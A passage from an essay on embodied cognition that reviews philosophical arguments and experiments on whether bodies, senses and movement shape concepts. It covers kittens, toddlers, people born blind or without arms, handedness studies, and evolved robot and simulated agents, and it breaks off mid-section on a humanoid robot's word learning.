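Critics object that a notebook and human memory don't do the same job. Robert Rupert notes that people remember a pair of words better when they make up the link between them themselves, and a notebook need not work that way. Wheeler replies that the quirks of human memory need not set the standard, and that the same standard should apply to both. But that standard still has to be specified. Kirchhoff (2014), in *Extended cognition and constitution*, argues that the parity principle either counts too much as part of the mind or leaves no way to decide how finely to compare the jobs. A review of Clark's *Supersizing the Mind* in Notre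 Dame Philosophical Reviews raises the same worry about how rough the likeness can be before Otto's notes stop being beliefs.

Shapiro raises a different problem, which applies even if the argument succeeds. Embodied cognition began with the idea that bodies matter, whereas functionalism implies that anything doing the same job will serve as well. Clark describes three accountants who illustrate the problem. Ada adds up long columns of figures by jotting down intermediate results and glancing back at them. Adder, a snake-like creature, lies on a touch screen and produces the same figures by wriggling. Odder does in its head some of the steps that the others do outside theirs. For a functionalist, all three may have the same thoughts about the accounts. So the argument that makes Ada's hand part of her thinking also implies that a body like Adder's could do the same job.

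In *Flesh matters*, Shapiro proposes that we stop judging the body's importance by whether it is part of cognition. Some theorists think the body does some of the computing. Others think it constrains thought, so that creatures with different bodies will think differently. Shapiro finds the second view more interesting, and it doesn't require the body to be part of cognition. The conceptualization thesis could therefore be true of machines even if Adams and Aizawa are right about coupling.

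Clark accepts that the body is replaceable. In *Pressing the Flesh* he proposes that, for the purposes of cognitive science, a body is whatever does certain jobs: it is where an agent's decisions first take effect, where sensing and acting meet, and what lets the agent use its surroundings to save mental effort. A body in this sense could be virtual or spread across several places.

Clark makes one exception, for the experience of space. He doubts that anyone can really imagine creatures who see the world upside down but climb, reach and plan without ever making a mistake or being surprised, because seeing which way is up seems to involve being ready to act accordingly. If so, this readiness is strictly part of the experience. It needn't lead to any movement, so a paralyzed person can have it, and Clark finds no reason to think it requires a human shape.

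### Bodies that keep themselves alive

Clark's definition of a body does not mention that human bodies are alive, which other theorists consider essential. Enactive views hold that thinking arises from an agent's activity, and Francisco Varela, Evan Thompson and Ezequiel Di Paolo developed a version that starts from biology. A bacterium uses sugar to rebuild its membrane, and the membrane holds together the chemistry that does the rebuilding. Varela and the biologist Humberto Maturana called this self-production autopoiesis.

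A bacterium can also fail to keep itself going, so things can be good or bad for it. Sugar is food because of what the bacterium does with it, not because of the molecule alone. Di Paolo added that self-production isn't enough, since a cell might keep rebuilding itself without registering that conditions were getting worse. The cell must also be able to detect this and respond. These philosophers see thinking as a richer form of the same activity, with no sharp line between mind and life.

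On this view, sensors, motors and a closed loop between them are not enough for a robot to think. In the grip model, an engineer chose the value of p*. Crushing cups does not harm the robot or threaten its existence, whereas a person who crushes a cup of hot coffee gets burned.

In *Minding the Body*, Robert Hanna makes the still stronger claim that human consciousness necessarily involves all of the body's vital systems and organs. Someone could accept this claim about consciousness and still think that an unconscious machine could sort cups and reason about them.

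Functionalists answer that staying alive matters to thinking because it makes some outcomes better than others for the agent. Something else could do the same, such as the demanding digital goal that Ma and Narayanan proposed. Clark adds that humans happen to digest food with the same body they use to sense and act, and that separate bodies could do these things.

Humans and fruit flies both have enzymes that break down alcohol, but the two enzymes have unrelated sequences, different shapes and different chemistry. Wheeler uses this example against Adams and Aizawa's suggestion that a process as distinctive as thinking probably needs equally distinctive machinery. The example doesn't count against Varela and his colleagues, who define life by its organization, not its chemistry. By their definition, ordinary robots don't qualify as living, but a machine that continually rebuilt its own parts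 and acted to protect that process might.

The two sides therefore disagree about which job is essential. The enactive case is strongest for concepts like food, poison and danger, which apply to things because of how those things can affect a living creature. It is weaker for concepts like square, since an agent can sort shapes and reason about them without having anything at stake.

### A learner trained on a robot's recordings

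An imaginary case shows where these positions differ. A wheeled robot with a camera and a two-fingered gripper spends a year in a kitchen and learns to fetch, fill and stack cups. Engineers save every sensor reading and motor command, then train a neural network on this record until it can predict each reading from the earlier readings and commands. The network has no body and has never moved anything. Coelho Mollo and Millière imagined a similar record of human lives to ask what a model's states refer to. Here the question is whether the network has the robot's concept of a cup.

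| Position | The robot | The learner |
|---|---|---|
| The body is only a cause | has the concept | has the same concept, if the record is rich enough |
| The body is a part, because of coupling | has the concept | lacks a part of it |
| Only function matters | has the concept | has it as far as it sorts and reasons alike |
| Spatial concepts include a readiness to act | has them | has them only if it is ready to act |
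| Concepts need a living body | has none | has none |

If the body is only a cause, the learner is like a brain in a vat, an imaginary brain kept alive in chemicals and given the signals a body would have sent. Gallagher, in *Embodied and Enactive Approaches to Cognition*, explains that some embodied theorists would expect such a brain to work like any other, because they think only the brain's representation of the body matters to thinking. One of them, Alvin Goldman, cautions that what the brain's states are about probably depends on what it interacts with, so its thoughts would have different contents from those of an ordinary brain. The learner's states might likewise be about recordings.

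The coupling argument has a clear result for the learner but an awkward one for the robot. When the robot is holding a cup, its hand and controller are coupled. But when it is in a corridor and works out that the cup it left near the edge of the table may fall, no cup is affecting it. If coupling is what makes the body part of the concept, the robot seems to lose that part whenever it thinks about cups from a distance.

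For a functionalist, the learner's lack of motors is a real difference, because the robot's concept leads to grasping and the learner's doesn't. Clark's point about paralysis suggests a way to judge how much this matters. Engineers could connect the learner to the robot's body. If it gripped a cup properly on the first attempt, it already had the readiness to act and lacked only the means. If it needed months of practice, it had lacked the readiness too.

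Engineers could also test the conceptualization thesis by training one learner on the gripper robot's record and an identical learner on the record of a robot with a suction cup in the same kitchen. Both learners would then sort the same new objects. If one put jars with cups and the other put jars with plates, the robots' bodies would have shaped the concepts of learners that didn't have those bodies. This would support the conceptualization thesis and count against the claim that only an agent's own body can shape its concepts. It wouldn't test the living-body view, which implies the same answer for the robot and for both learners.

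The simplest test is to ask the robot and the learner about cups, for example which of several new ones would survive a fall. The learner may well do worse, but for a reason that doesn't depend on whether the body is part of the concept. If the robot always squeezed paper cups gently and china cups firmly, the record contains no paper cup under a firm grip and no china cup under a gentle one. The learner may guess what would happen from how cardboard boxes behaved, but only the robot can check, by squeezing a paper cup harder.

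The equations show why. If the learner runs the grip controller on the record, the pressure p becomes a fixed list of past readings r(t), and only one equation remains:

du/dt = k · (p* − r(t))

The learner still uses the readings to choose a command, but the command no longer changes the next reading. If the learner ordered a squeeze that would flatten the cup, the next reading would still be the one the robot got when it held the cup gently. The learner is in much the same position as one of the kittens in a famous experiment, which rode in a carriage while another kitten walked. Engineers could fill some of the gaps by making the robot occasionally squeeze at random, which would crush a few cups, but the learner still couldn't choose which squeeze to try next.

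A simulator would remove this limit without a physical hand, because it would calculate each new pressure from the learner's own command. A fair test would therefore compare three learners, one with the record, one with a simulated body and one with a physical body. If the learner with the record did worse than the other two, and those two did equally well, the loop would matter but the physical body wouldn't. If the learner with the simulated body also did worse than the one with the physical body, the body might be part of the concept, or the simulator might have left out something, such as heat. Engineers could improve the simulator and repeat the test, and the simulator explanation would gain support each time the gap shrank.

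If all three learners did equally well on every test, a philosopher could still insist that those without a physical body lacked part of the concept. But the missing part would not affect how they sorted cups or what they concluded about them, so no further experiment of this kind could show that it was missing.

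## Do people with different bodies or senses have different concepts?

An engineer could give two identical learners different bodies and compare what they learn. Psychologists can't do that to people, so they compare people whose bodies or senses already differ, such as people born blind and people who see, people born without arms and people who have them, or left-handers and right-handers. They can run a mild version of the engineer's experiment with small children by letting one child handle a toy while another only watches. Researchers have run much more extreme versions with animals.

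### One kitten walks and another rides

In 1963 the psychologists Richard Held and Alan Hein published an experiment on ten pairs of kittens. Eight of the pairs lived in darkness until they were two to three months old and strong enough to walk in a harness. Each pair then spent three hours a day in a drum with striped walls. One kitten walked, and a system of bars carried the other through the same turns in a small carriage. Both saw the stripes move in much the same way, but only the walker changed its view by its own steps.

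When Held and Hein lowered the kittens toward a table, the walkers stretched out their paws in time to meet it, as ordinary kittens do, but the riders did not. They also placed the kittens on a bridge over a sheet of glass, with a surface just beneath the glass on one side and far below it on the other. The walkers always stepped off on the shallow side, while the riders went to either side. After two days of running free in a lighted room, the riders behaved normally.

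Held and Hein's kitten experiment bears on whether a body changes the information a learner gets. Nearly the same light reached both kittens' eyes, but only the kitten that walked could learn how each step changed its view. The experiment is weaker evidence about concepts, because it tested stepping and reaching rather than sorting. The kitten that rode may have seen the drop without having learned to connect what it saw with moving its own legs. Its recovery in two days fits that explanation, since that seems a short time to learn to see depth from nothing.

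### Children who moved the toy themselves

*Developing embodied cognition* (Wellsby and Pexman, 2014) describes an experiment in which an adult showed two-year-olds a new object, called it a "wug", and moved it either vertically or horizontally. Some of the children then moved it in the same direction. Afterward, all the children were asked to pick the wug from two new objects, one taller and one wider than the original. Those who had moved the wug up and down tended to choose the taller object, and those who had moved it sideways tended to choose the wider one. Children who had only watched showed no such pattern.

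In a related experiment, two-year-olds played with a hinged object that had a made-up name. They were more likely to extend the name to differently shaped objects with a hinge than to similarly shaped objects without one.

Here a movement changed a category, at least for one new word on one afternoon. It's less clear whether the movement only helped cause the children's concept or became part of it. The wug researchers thought it became part of the concept. In their view, the child stored the movement along with the object and re-created it when judging the new ones, as Barsalou's theory would predict. But lifting a toy up and down also draws attention to its height, and a child who remembered the wug as tall would make the same choice without re-creating anything. Researchers could separate the two accounts by drawing the watchers' attention to height without the lifting movement, perhaps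 by sliding the toy behind a tall, narrow window. If the watchers then chose the tall object too, handling would be just one of several ways to produce that choice.

Wellsby and Pexman also describe brain scans of children aged five to seven who had learned made-up verbs, either by performing the action or by watching an adult perform it. When the children later heard the verbs, motor areas responded only to those they had learned by doing. This result is ambiguous in the same way, and psychologists have argued about that ambiguity in research on adults for two decades.

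### Kick, pick and lick

In 2004 Olaf Hauk, Ingrid Johnsrude and Friedemann Pulvermüller scanned people's brains while they silently read verbs such as "lick", "pick" and "kick". Each kind of verb activated parts of the motor system near or overlapping those that were active when the same people moved their tongue, fingers or feet. In 2005 Pulvermüller's group used magnetic pulses to briefly alter activity in the arm or leg area of the brain, in a study that was also small. People had to decide whether a string of letters was a word. After a pulse to the arm area they responded faster to arm verbs than to leg verbs, and after a pulse to the leg area they responded faster to leg verbs.

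Many theorists of embodied cognition took such results to mean that the motor system holds part of a verb's meaning. Bradford Mahon and Alfonso Caramazza replied in 2008 that activation could spread from a concept to the motor system without the motor system being part of the concept. Seeing a picture of a cup also activates the sound of the word "cup", but researchers don't usually conclude that the sound is part of the concept. On this view, someone who reads "kick" first retrieves the concept, and the leg area then responds because the concept and leg movement usually go together.

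The magnetic pulse experiments give only a partial answer. They show that the motor system can influence how fast people recognize a word, which shouldn't be possible if its activity were only a by-product. But a pulse can also alter activity in areas connected to its target, so the faster responses may not have come from the motor cortex itself.

*Memory and Representation of Vision-Related Verbs in Early Blind Individuals* (2025) distinguishes three possibilities. Sensory and motor activity might be necessary for a concept, help without being necessary, or do neither. These are hard to tell apart by scanning people with ordinary bodies, because all of those people have working motor systems.

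### An effect that eighteen laboratories could not find

Arthur Glenberg and Michael Kaschak reported a simpler test in 2002. People judged whether sentences made sense, and answered by releasing a central button and pressing another, either nearer to their body or farther away. Some sentences described movement toward the reader, such as "Art handed you the pen", and others described movement away. In the first experiment, with 35 people, responses were 155 milliseconds faster when the hand moved in the direction the sentence described. The average response took about 1,766 milliseconds, so the effect was roughly 9%. It became one of the best-known findings in embodied cognition.

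Nearly twenty years later, Morey, Kaschak and colleagues (2021) tried to repeat it in *A pre-registered, multi-lab non-replication of the action-sentence compatibility effect (ACE)*. Both of the original researchers took part. Before collecting data, the group published its method and criteria. It would treat an effect below 50 milliseconds as negligible, and only one above 100 milliseconds as consistent with the earlier literature. Eighteen laboratories tested 1,492 people and kept data from 1,278 after exclusions.

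The average times before native English speakers let go of the central button were as follows.

| | Press toward the body | Press away from the body |
|---|---|---|
| Sentence describes movement toward the reader | 1,928 ms | 1,929 ms |
| Sentence describes movement away | 1,941 ms | 1,942 ms |

To find the effect, one adds the two times for mismatched directions and subtracts the two for matched directions:

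(1,929 + 1,941) − (1,928 + 1,942) = 0 ms

The statistical margin was about half a percent either way. None of the eighteen laboratories found a reliable effect. The six that tested proficient non-native speakers had to discard many sentences because of errors, so their results deserve less weight, but they are consistent with the others.

*Embodied Processing at Six Linguistic Granularity Levels*, a consensus paper, argues that an average of zero could hide both positive and negative effects, because individual results formed a cluster of each in almost every laboratory. The paper also notes that the procedure was complicated, since people heard the sentences and the required direction could change on every trial.

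Differences among the sentences may explain the clusters. Each participant heard a given sentence in only one of the four combinations, so one person's matched and mismatched trials contained different sentences. Four lists rotated the sentences among the combinations. The recordings ran from about 1.0 to 2.1 seconds. If one group of sentences took longer to hear or understand, some lists would produce an apparent effect and others its reverse, even if the motor system played no part. Morey and colleagues found signs that differences among sentences contribute to the effect's unreliability, but they did not test whether those differences explain the clusters.

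The failed replication removes one piece of evidence that bodily activity is part of understanding a sentence. As Morey and colleagues point out, it doesn't affect the evidence from brain scans or other kinds of behavioral experiment. Even a successful replication would not have refuted Mahon and Caramazza's reply, because activation that spreads from a concept to the arm could also speed up the arm's movement. A better test is to find people who lack the relevant part of the motor system and see what they fail to understand.

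### Recognizing hand actions without hands

According to one theory, people understand each other's actions by covertly imitating them in their own motor systems. An observer who sees someone cutting with scissors would recognize the action from this imitation. People born without arms can't imitate arm movements this way, because they have never made them and the strips of motor cortex that would have controlled an arm serve neighboring body parts instead.

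Vannuscorps and Caramazza (2016), in *Typical action perception and interpretation without motor simulation*, ran eight experiments with people born with no arms or severely shortened ones. Despite some variation between individuals, they perceived, predicted, understood and remembered arm actions as efficiently as other people. Like other people, they also tended to see a moving arm slightly ahead of its real position, except when that position would be awkward for a human arm to reach. Researchers had regarded this pattern as a sign of covert imitation, but these participants must have learned the limits of human arms in some other way, presumably by watching.

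The two researchers later changed part of their conclusion. In *Effector-specific motor simulation supplements core action recognition processes in adverse conditions*, Vannuscorps and Caramazza (2023) added three participants to the original five and compared all eight with 27 people with typical bodies. In one task, participants watched an actress mime actions such as playing the guitar, in clips that lengthened in steps from a third of a second to about 2.6 seconds. Participants born without typical arms needed a median of 4.3 steps to name the action, and the comparison group needed 4.7.

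Another task showed the actor only as a dozen moving dots, one for each main joint. Seven participants with legs but without typical arms recognized a median of 10 of 20 arm actions, against 14 in the comparison group. They did as well as the comparison group on actions that didn't depend on the arms, with a median of 18 against 17. The eighth participant, who had neither typical arms nor legs, did worse on both kinds of action. Participants recognized nearly all of the same arm actions when they appeared in ordinary video.

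Being able to make a movement therefore seems to help people recognize it from a poor view, but it doesn't seem necessary when the view is good. This counts against the claim that a person's own arm movements are an indispensable part of a concept such as cutting, though they may still be one of the things most people use to understand it. The results also suggest that human-like categories of action don't require every part of a human body. But the group was small and mixed. One participant had working hands a few centimeters below the shoulders, and others had a few fingers. All had spent their lives watching people with arms, and most had legs to act with.

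*Decoding tool actions regardless of the observed acting body part* describes brain scans of seven people born without hands and eighteen with hands, who watched videos of someone using tools with either a hand or a foot. In both groups, brain responses differed between simple and complex tool use, whichever limb the person used. An action category may depend more on what the tool does than on which limb holds it. If so, an agent with an unusual body could acquire the category more easily, provided it can tell what tools are for.

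### Good on the right, good on the left

Left-handers and right-handers have almost the same body but use it differently. In *Embodiment of Abstract Concepts*, Casasanto (2009) asked whether this difference affects how they think about abstract matters such as honesty and sadness. In five experiments, separate groups decided where on a page to draw a good and a bad animal, judged fictional creatures shown on the left and right, or chose between two products or job candidates described side by side. Participants tended to associate good things with the side of their dominant hand.

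*Where the ‘bad’ and the ‘good’ go* reports a direct replication of the first experiment with 2,222 people in 12 countries, and the results support the original finding. The left-handers' preference is unlikely to come from language, since English idioms associate right with good and left with bad, as in "right-hand man" and "two left feet."

The association also changes when people's use of their hands changes. *When left is "Right"* describes right-handed people who had lost the use of one hand after a stroke. Those with a disabled left hand still placed good things on the right, but those with a disabled right hand placed them on the left, as left-handers do. Healthy right-handers showed a similar pattern after the researchers temporarily handicapped one of their hands. This makes it more likely that ease of movement, rather than an inherited difference between left-handed and right-handed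 brains, produces the association.

*Ultimate Grounding of Abstract Concepts* takes the five experiments as evidence that abstract concepts must be tied in some way to sensing and moving. The experiments do support a mild version of the conceptualization thesis, because a bodily difference predicts a mental one. But left-handers and right-handers agree that honesty is good, and differ in which side they associate with goodness. On Rey's distinction between concepts and conceptions, this would be a difference in their conceptions of goodness. It still affected which job candidate people preferred in one experiment. The association also changes quickly when someone loses the use of a hand, which suggests that experience keeps adjusting it, as one would expect if the body causes the association rather than being part of it.

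### What people born blind know about animals and color

In the 1980s, Barbara Landau and Lila Gleitman found that a blind four-year-old, Kelli, understood that color belongs to physical objects and that only eyes can detect it. The philosopher John Locke had argued that no explanation could make a blind person understand color. He thought someone blind might learn to call marigolds yellow but, unlike Kelli, believe that "yellow" described how the flowers feel to the touch.

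Marina Bedny of Johns Hopkins University, Koster-Hale and colleagues later made a more detailed comparison in *There’s more to “sparkle” than meets the eye* (2019). They asked 25 adults blind from birth and 22 sighted adults about verbs of seeing, touching, and giving off light or sound. The two groups agreed on which visual verbs were similar in meaning. Both distinguished staring, which is intense and prolonged, from peeking, which is brief, and a flash from a steady glow.

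Knowledge of particular objects is patchier. Kim, Elli and Bedny (2019), in *Knowledge of animal appearance among sighted and blind adults*, gave 20 people blind from birth and 20 sighted people cards with the names of 30 animals, in Braille or print. Participants sorted the cards into piles by shape, then skin texture, then color. For each group, the researchers could make a table of how often people put each pair of animals in the same pile, then correlate one group's table with the other's. This method of comparing two systems by whether they place the same items near to or far from each other is called representational similarity analysis, and it also works for brains and neural networks.

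A correlation of 1 means the tables rank the pairs identically, and 0 means they are unrelated. The last column is an index of how easily sighted people put each feature into words. The index is higher when they use fewer words and agree more about them.

| Sorting by | Blind group and sighted group | One sighted person and the sighted group | One blind person and the sighted group | Ease of description |
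|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shape | 0.81 | 0.60 | 0.46 | 0.11 |
| Skin texture | 0.77 | 0.74 | 0.44 | 0.17 |
| Color | 0.35 | 0.53 | 0.12 | 0.47 |

Blind and sighted people agreed less about animals' color than about any other feature of their appearance. This suggests that blind people don't learn what animals look like mainly by remembering descriptions, because color is the easiest feature to describe and should then have produced the most agreement. When sorting animals by color, sighted people put pigs with flamingos because both are pink, and polar bears with sheep and swans because they are white. Blind people formed no such groups. Their color piles partly followed biological kinship, which was unrelated to how sighted people sorted by color.

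Kim and colleagues infer that blind people often work out an animal's appearance from what kind of animal it is. Someone who knows that a robin is a bird can infer that it has feathers and wings. This works well for shape and texture but badly for color, because related animals often differ in color and unrelated animals often share one. This kind of reasoning also misses detail. Only the sighted participants grouped hippos, rhinos, elephants and pigs together by skin texture. Both groups ranked elephants and rhinos as larger than bears and cows, but only the sighted participants ranked bears as larger than cows.

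Kim, Bedny and others later tested this idea on color, comparing 20 blind and 19 sighted adults in 2021. Both groups understood that two bananas are likely to be the same color, and why (National Eye Institute, 2021). Blind people could also make such judgments about invented objects, according to Emma Barratt, a writer for the British Psychological Society. But only half of the blind participants called bananas yellow and polar bears white, while all the sighted participants did.

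Hauptman, Keil and colleagues (2025), in *Learning visual appearance from language is mediated by causal intuitive theories*, asked 19 blind and 59 sighted adults how many colors various manufactured things would have. Half of the 60 items were things for which color serves a purpose, such as a book of fairy tales, and half were things like an instruction manual. The blind participants' estimates rose with how useful color would be to the object (a correlation of 0.82), as did the sighted participants' (0.84). One blind and one sighted participant reached similar answers in different ways: the blind participant explained that fairy tale books are for children and that color catches a child's attention, while the sighted one recalled the books at home.

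These studies bear on whether human-like categories require human-like senses. Sight appears unnecessary for understanding verbs of seeing and for reasoning about why things have colors, but it does affect fine distinctions among animals.

### Knowing a fact and using it

People can know a fact without using it to organize what they know. In 2007, Andrew Connolly and colleagues found that most blind participants could accurately name the colors of fruits and vegetables but, unlike sighted participants, didn't use color when sorting them into groups. If a concept is a state that someone uses to sort and reason, the two groups have different concepts, even though both would say that tomatoes are red.

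Speed, Poort and colleagues (2025), in *Haptic Compensation in Blind People's Conceptual Representations*, asked 17 early-blind and 17 sighted Dutch speakers to rate 100 nouns from 0 to 5 for how strongly people experience each thing through each of six senses. Averages of such ratings, which often also cover movement of different body parts, are called sensorimotor norms. The groups' vision ratings didn't differ reliably (4.09 for blind participants and 4.36 for sighted participants). Blind participants gave higher touch ratings than sighted participants (3.35 against 2.74), in every category except animals.

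Speed and colleagues asked how "people" experience things, not how "you" do, because they expected blind participants to rate vision zero if asked about themselves. The high visual ratings therefore show that blind people know how much others rely on sight, but not that their own concepts contain anything visual. Three of the 17 blind participants had also lost their sight at two and a half or later, so they had seen a good deal as small children.

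Mamus, Speed and colleagues (2025), in *Gestural and Verbal Evidence of Conceptual Representation Differences*, compared 30 early-blind and 30 sighted Turkish speakers without asking them about the senses. Participants had six seconds to convey each word by gesture alone, and later listed features of the same things. The blind participants produced as many gestures as the sighted for things one can handle, such as a spoon, but fewer for animals and for large objects such as a bridge. They also less often traced an outline in the air or acted out an animal's movements. Their lists of features resembled those of sighted participants but differed in detail, mostly for animals.

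Some of this may reflect skill in gesturing rather than differences in concepts. A person who has never seen anyone draw a bridge in the air has little reason to try it, even if they know that a bridge is long and arched. The feature lists don't depend on gesturing, and they also showed the largest differences for animals, which people mostly know by sight.

### Why blindness is a poor stand-in for having no body

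Even if people who have never seen can understand "sparkle," it doesn't follow that a program without a body can, because blind people still have their other senses. They have held round and smooth things and heard sounds that are brief or steady, faint or loud, which they can compare with a flash or a glow. Color is the best case for learning from words alone, because touch and hearing offer nothing like it.

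Blind people also move. They walk around a table to find out how big it is, turn an unfamiliar object over in their hands, and ask a question when a description confuses them. In this respect they are like the kittens that walked on their own in Held and Hein's experiment. A program trained only on text has neither touch nor movement, so we can infer little from studies of blind people about what it could learn.

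*Neural specialization for ‘visual’ concepts emerges in the absence of vision* (2025), from Bedny's laboratory, reports that blind and sighted people differ in how they judge similarities among birds and mammals, and differ less in how they judge similarities among places. Yet in both groups, parts of the temporal and parietal lobes specialize in living things. One explanation is that people inherit a brain organized by ancestors who could see, so a blind person's concepts might still be shaped partly by vision. Another is that language and the other senses are enough to produce the specialization. The scans can't distinguish between these explanations. The brain also adapts to blindness. According to *Towards Strong Inference in Research on Embodiment*, the occipital lobe, which handles vision in sighted people, responds to language in people born blind and may give them extra capacity for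 it.

Studies that remove one ability at a time can't show whether a learner needs at least one of several abilities. Someone without sight can still learn the shape of a cup by touch, and someone without hands can learn it by sight. Comparing either with other people would suggest that the missing ability was unnecessary, but it wouldn't follow that a learner could do without both.

The comparison can also make programs look worse off than they are. A large language model reads far more text than any person hears in a lifetime, and can retain arbitrary facts that half of Kim's blind participants didn't know, such as the colors of polar bears and bananas. Researchers can't test a person who has learned only from text, because someone who had never seen, heard, touched or moved would have no way to learn a language.

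## Do artificial agents form categories that depend on their bodies?

Experiments on robots and simulated agents can be better controlled than experiments on people, because an engineer can choose the agent's body, its controller and everything it experiences. But if engineers build a robot that can learn words only through its posture, its words will depend on its posture, and this is poor evidence that other learners need posture too. So for each experiment it matters what the engineers built in and what the agent learned.

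Most of these experiments date from 1997 to 2019, and their controllers are tiny by present standards. Some have only a dozen or so artificial neurons, so researchers can examine closely how the agent sorts things.

### Catching circles and avoiding diamonds

*The Dynamics of Active Categorical Perception in an Evolved Model Agent* (Beer, 2003) analyzes one such agent, a simulated disk 30 units wide that slides left and right while objects fall toward it one at a time. Its eye consists of seven rays that fan out above it over 30 degrees. An object that crosses a ray triggers that ray's sensor, and the signal is stronger the closer the object is. The sensors feed five artificial neurons, which drive two motors.

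Beer fixed the agent's body, eye and wiring diagram, and artificial evolution set the strength of each connection and the speed at which each neuron responds. Beer also chose the categories by scoring controllers on whether the agent ended up under circles and far from diamonds. The agent therefore evolved a way to tell the two categories apart but didn't discover them itself.

Seven of fourteen attempts, with slightly different set-ups, scored above 90%. The best agent scored 97% on 10,000 new drops. It first centers the falling object in its view, then sweeps back and forth beneath it. If the object is a circle, the sweeps shrink until the agent sits directly below. If it is a diamond, the agent pauses at its second change of direction and then moves away. Its seven rays give a crude picture, and Beer thinks the sweeping probably exaggerates the small differences between the two shapes.

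One of the agent's errors results from the symmetry of its body and controller. If a diamond falls exactly above its center, nothing makes the agent move to one side rather than the other, so it stays where it is and catches the diamond.

To find where the agent draws the line, Beer blended the two shapes. With R as the distance from an object's center to its edge in direction φ, and α running from 0 for a circle to 1 for a diamond,

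R(φ) = (1 − α) · R_circle(φ) + α · R_diamond(φ)

The agent switched from catching to avoiding at an α of about 0.3. A circle extends 15 units to each side and a diamond about 21.2, so the width of the blended shape at that point is

2 · (0.7 · 15 + 0.3 · 21.2) ≈ 33.7

Beer suspected that the agent was responding to width, and tested it with ellipses, wedges, diamonds of various sizes and flat horizontal lines. It reacted to all of them in much the same way, switching from catching to avoiding at a width of about 33. It also often caught objects in a second band of widths around 40, a quirk that evolution had not removed because there was no selection pressure against it.

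The agent catches a small diamond and avoids an ellipse 36 units wide, so its category isn't "circle." It classifies the two shapes used in evolution as a person would, but many others differently.

Beer also looked for the moment when the agent decides. If a circle turned into a diamond in mid-fall, the agent could still change its response until very late, and its commitment to a response came and went as the object fell. When Beer held an object still just above the agent, the agent did the opposite of what it had evolved to do, centering the diamond and avoiding the circle. This never happens in a normal fall, because by the time the object is that close, the agent is already under the circle or well away from the diamond.

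Hoffmann and Pfeifer see this as a different picture of what a category is. A symbolic program would contain a token for "diamond," but no one can point to where this controller stores circles or diamonds. On their view, the categories are behaviors, and a circle is a thing the agent catches. Clark called the work a tour de force in his commentary, *Forces, Fields, and the Role of Knowledge in Action*. He read it as an attempt to extend this style of explanation to behavior that, on the surface, seems to call for more traditional accounts.

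Critics argue that harder tasks need identifiable representations that an agent can arrange in a hierarchy. Hoffmann and Pfeifer suggest that the stable patterns into which a body and its controller settle, such as a trot or a gallop, could serve as "proto-symbols" for further processing. Beer's agent has a category for circles but does no such processing. It can't infer anything from an object's being a circle, so it has no concept of one.

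### Measuring a cylinder by driving around it

In 1997 Pfeifer and Scheier reported that mobile robots could reliably tell big wooden cylinders from small ones only if they coordinated their movements with what they sensed. Buhrmann and colleagues explain that such a robot can measure size by driving around the cylinder while keeping the reading of a distance sensor nearly constant, because the speeds of its two wheels then depend on how tight the circle is.

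The geometry is simple. If the midpoint between the wheels is at distance R from the cylinder's center, and the wheels are a distance w apart, then

outer wheel speed / inner wheel speed = (R + w/2) / (R − w/2)

Suppose the wheels are 6 centimeters apart and their midpoint stays 5 centimeters from the surface. Around a cylinder with a radius of 1 centimeter, R is 6 and the ratio is 9/3, or 3. Around a cylinder with a radius of 7 centimeters, R is 12 and the ratio is 15/9, or about 1.7. A narrower robot, with wheels 4 centimeters apart, would have ratios of 2 and 1.4 for the same two cylinders.

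The two robots' bodies give them different sensor readings from the same cylinders. But both robots get a higher ratio from the smaller cylinder, and each could learn a cutoff that sorts the cylinders as the other does, so the different readings don't have to lead to different categories.

A robot's categories can depend on its body if it sorts objects by what it can do with them. Hoffmann and Pfeifer describe a robot that can grasp a small cylinder but not a big one. If it sorted cylinders by whether it could grasp them, the cutoff would be the widest opening of its gripper, and a robot with a larger gripper would have a different cutoff. This category depends on the body because it is a category of things the robot itself can hold. A robot with a small gripper could still learn, by watching, which cylinders a robot with a larger gripper can grasp.

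Buhrmann and colleagues built an even simpler simulated agent, and made a small change to its body. The agent moves along a circular track past two bumps, one narrow and one wide, and has a single distance sensor. It has to approach the narrow bump and leave the wide one. The bumps vary in height and position, so no single reading can settle which is which. The controller receives only the rate at which the reading changes. If h(p) is the reading at position p and v is the agent's velocity, the signal is

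signal = h′(p) · v

where h′(p) is the slope of the bump. An agent that stands still receives a signal of zero, so by design this one cannot sort anything without moving.

The researchers then considered what would happen if they reversed the motor, so that every command to go left moved the agent right. The bumps are symmetrical, so the slope on one side is the negative of the slope on the other, and

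h′(−p) · (−v) = h′(p) · v

The reversed agent should therefore receive the same signals on the opposite side of the bump and sort as before. Buhrmann and colleagues confirmed that it does. The agent's categories stayed the same despite the change to its body, but the change was mild, and the symmetry of the bumps guaranteed the result.

### Telling a ball from an egg by touch

Tuci, Massera and Nolfi (2009), in *Active categorical perception in an evolved anthropomorphic robotic arm*, had a simulated arm and hand sort objects without sight. Ten touch sensors on the palm and fingers detected only whether they were touching something, and other sensors measured the joint angles. The objects were a ball with a radius of 2.5 centimeters and a ball stretched to be 20% longer in one direction. The hand had four seconds with each.

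Beer had tied each category to an action, but Tuci and colleagues let the controller find its own labels. Two of its output neurons produced the labels, and evolution rewarded a controller if its values for balls never overlapped with its values for stretched balls. But a controller received no reward for its labels unless the palm was touching the object at the end of every trial, because the researchers thought it had to touch an object to feel its shape.

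The best controller gave an acceptable label in 3,587 of 3,600 tests, with the stretched ball turned to every angle in steps of one degree. Its hand grasped the object and let it roll slowly between the palm and the table. After about two seconds the arm settled into a fixed posture. The labels for the two shapes were close to their final values after a fifth of a second, but they kept separating until the end.

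The three best controllers from this run of evolution used quite different pairs of values as labels, although they had identical bodies. So when researchers compare the internal states of differently built robots, a difference between two controllers may not come from their bodies.

The sorting also depended on how the arm was bent at the start. Tuci and colleagues shifted one joint at a time by up to 30 degrees and moved the table so that the object still lay directly under the palm. The controller tolerated shifts of up to about 14 degrees at the shoulder from one of the two starting positions used in evolution, but small shifts from the other were enough to make it fail. Since the object and its position relative to the hand stayed the same, the controller's labels depended partly on the arm. However, a test counted as a success only if the label fell within the range established by earlier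 tests, so a controller that still gave the two shapes different labels could fail because both labels had drifted.

The 2009 paper left open how the controller told the shapes apart. In *Active categorical perception of object shapes in a simulated anthropomorphic robotic arm*, Tuci, Massera and Nolfi (2010) concluded that such agents use their movements to select the information they need and combine it over time. This agrees with what Lungarella and Sporns found about movement and camera images. But all the evolved arms had the same hand, so the experiments can't show whether an arm with a different hand, such as one with three fingers, would have sorted the objects differently.

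### Words that pass through posture

*Posture Affects How Robots and Infants Map Words to Objects* (Morse, Benitez and colleagues, 2015) reports parallel experiments on toddlers and an iCub, a humanoid robot modeled on a child. The robot had to learn that the made-up word "modi" named one of two objects, a red ball or a yellow cup.

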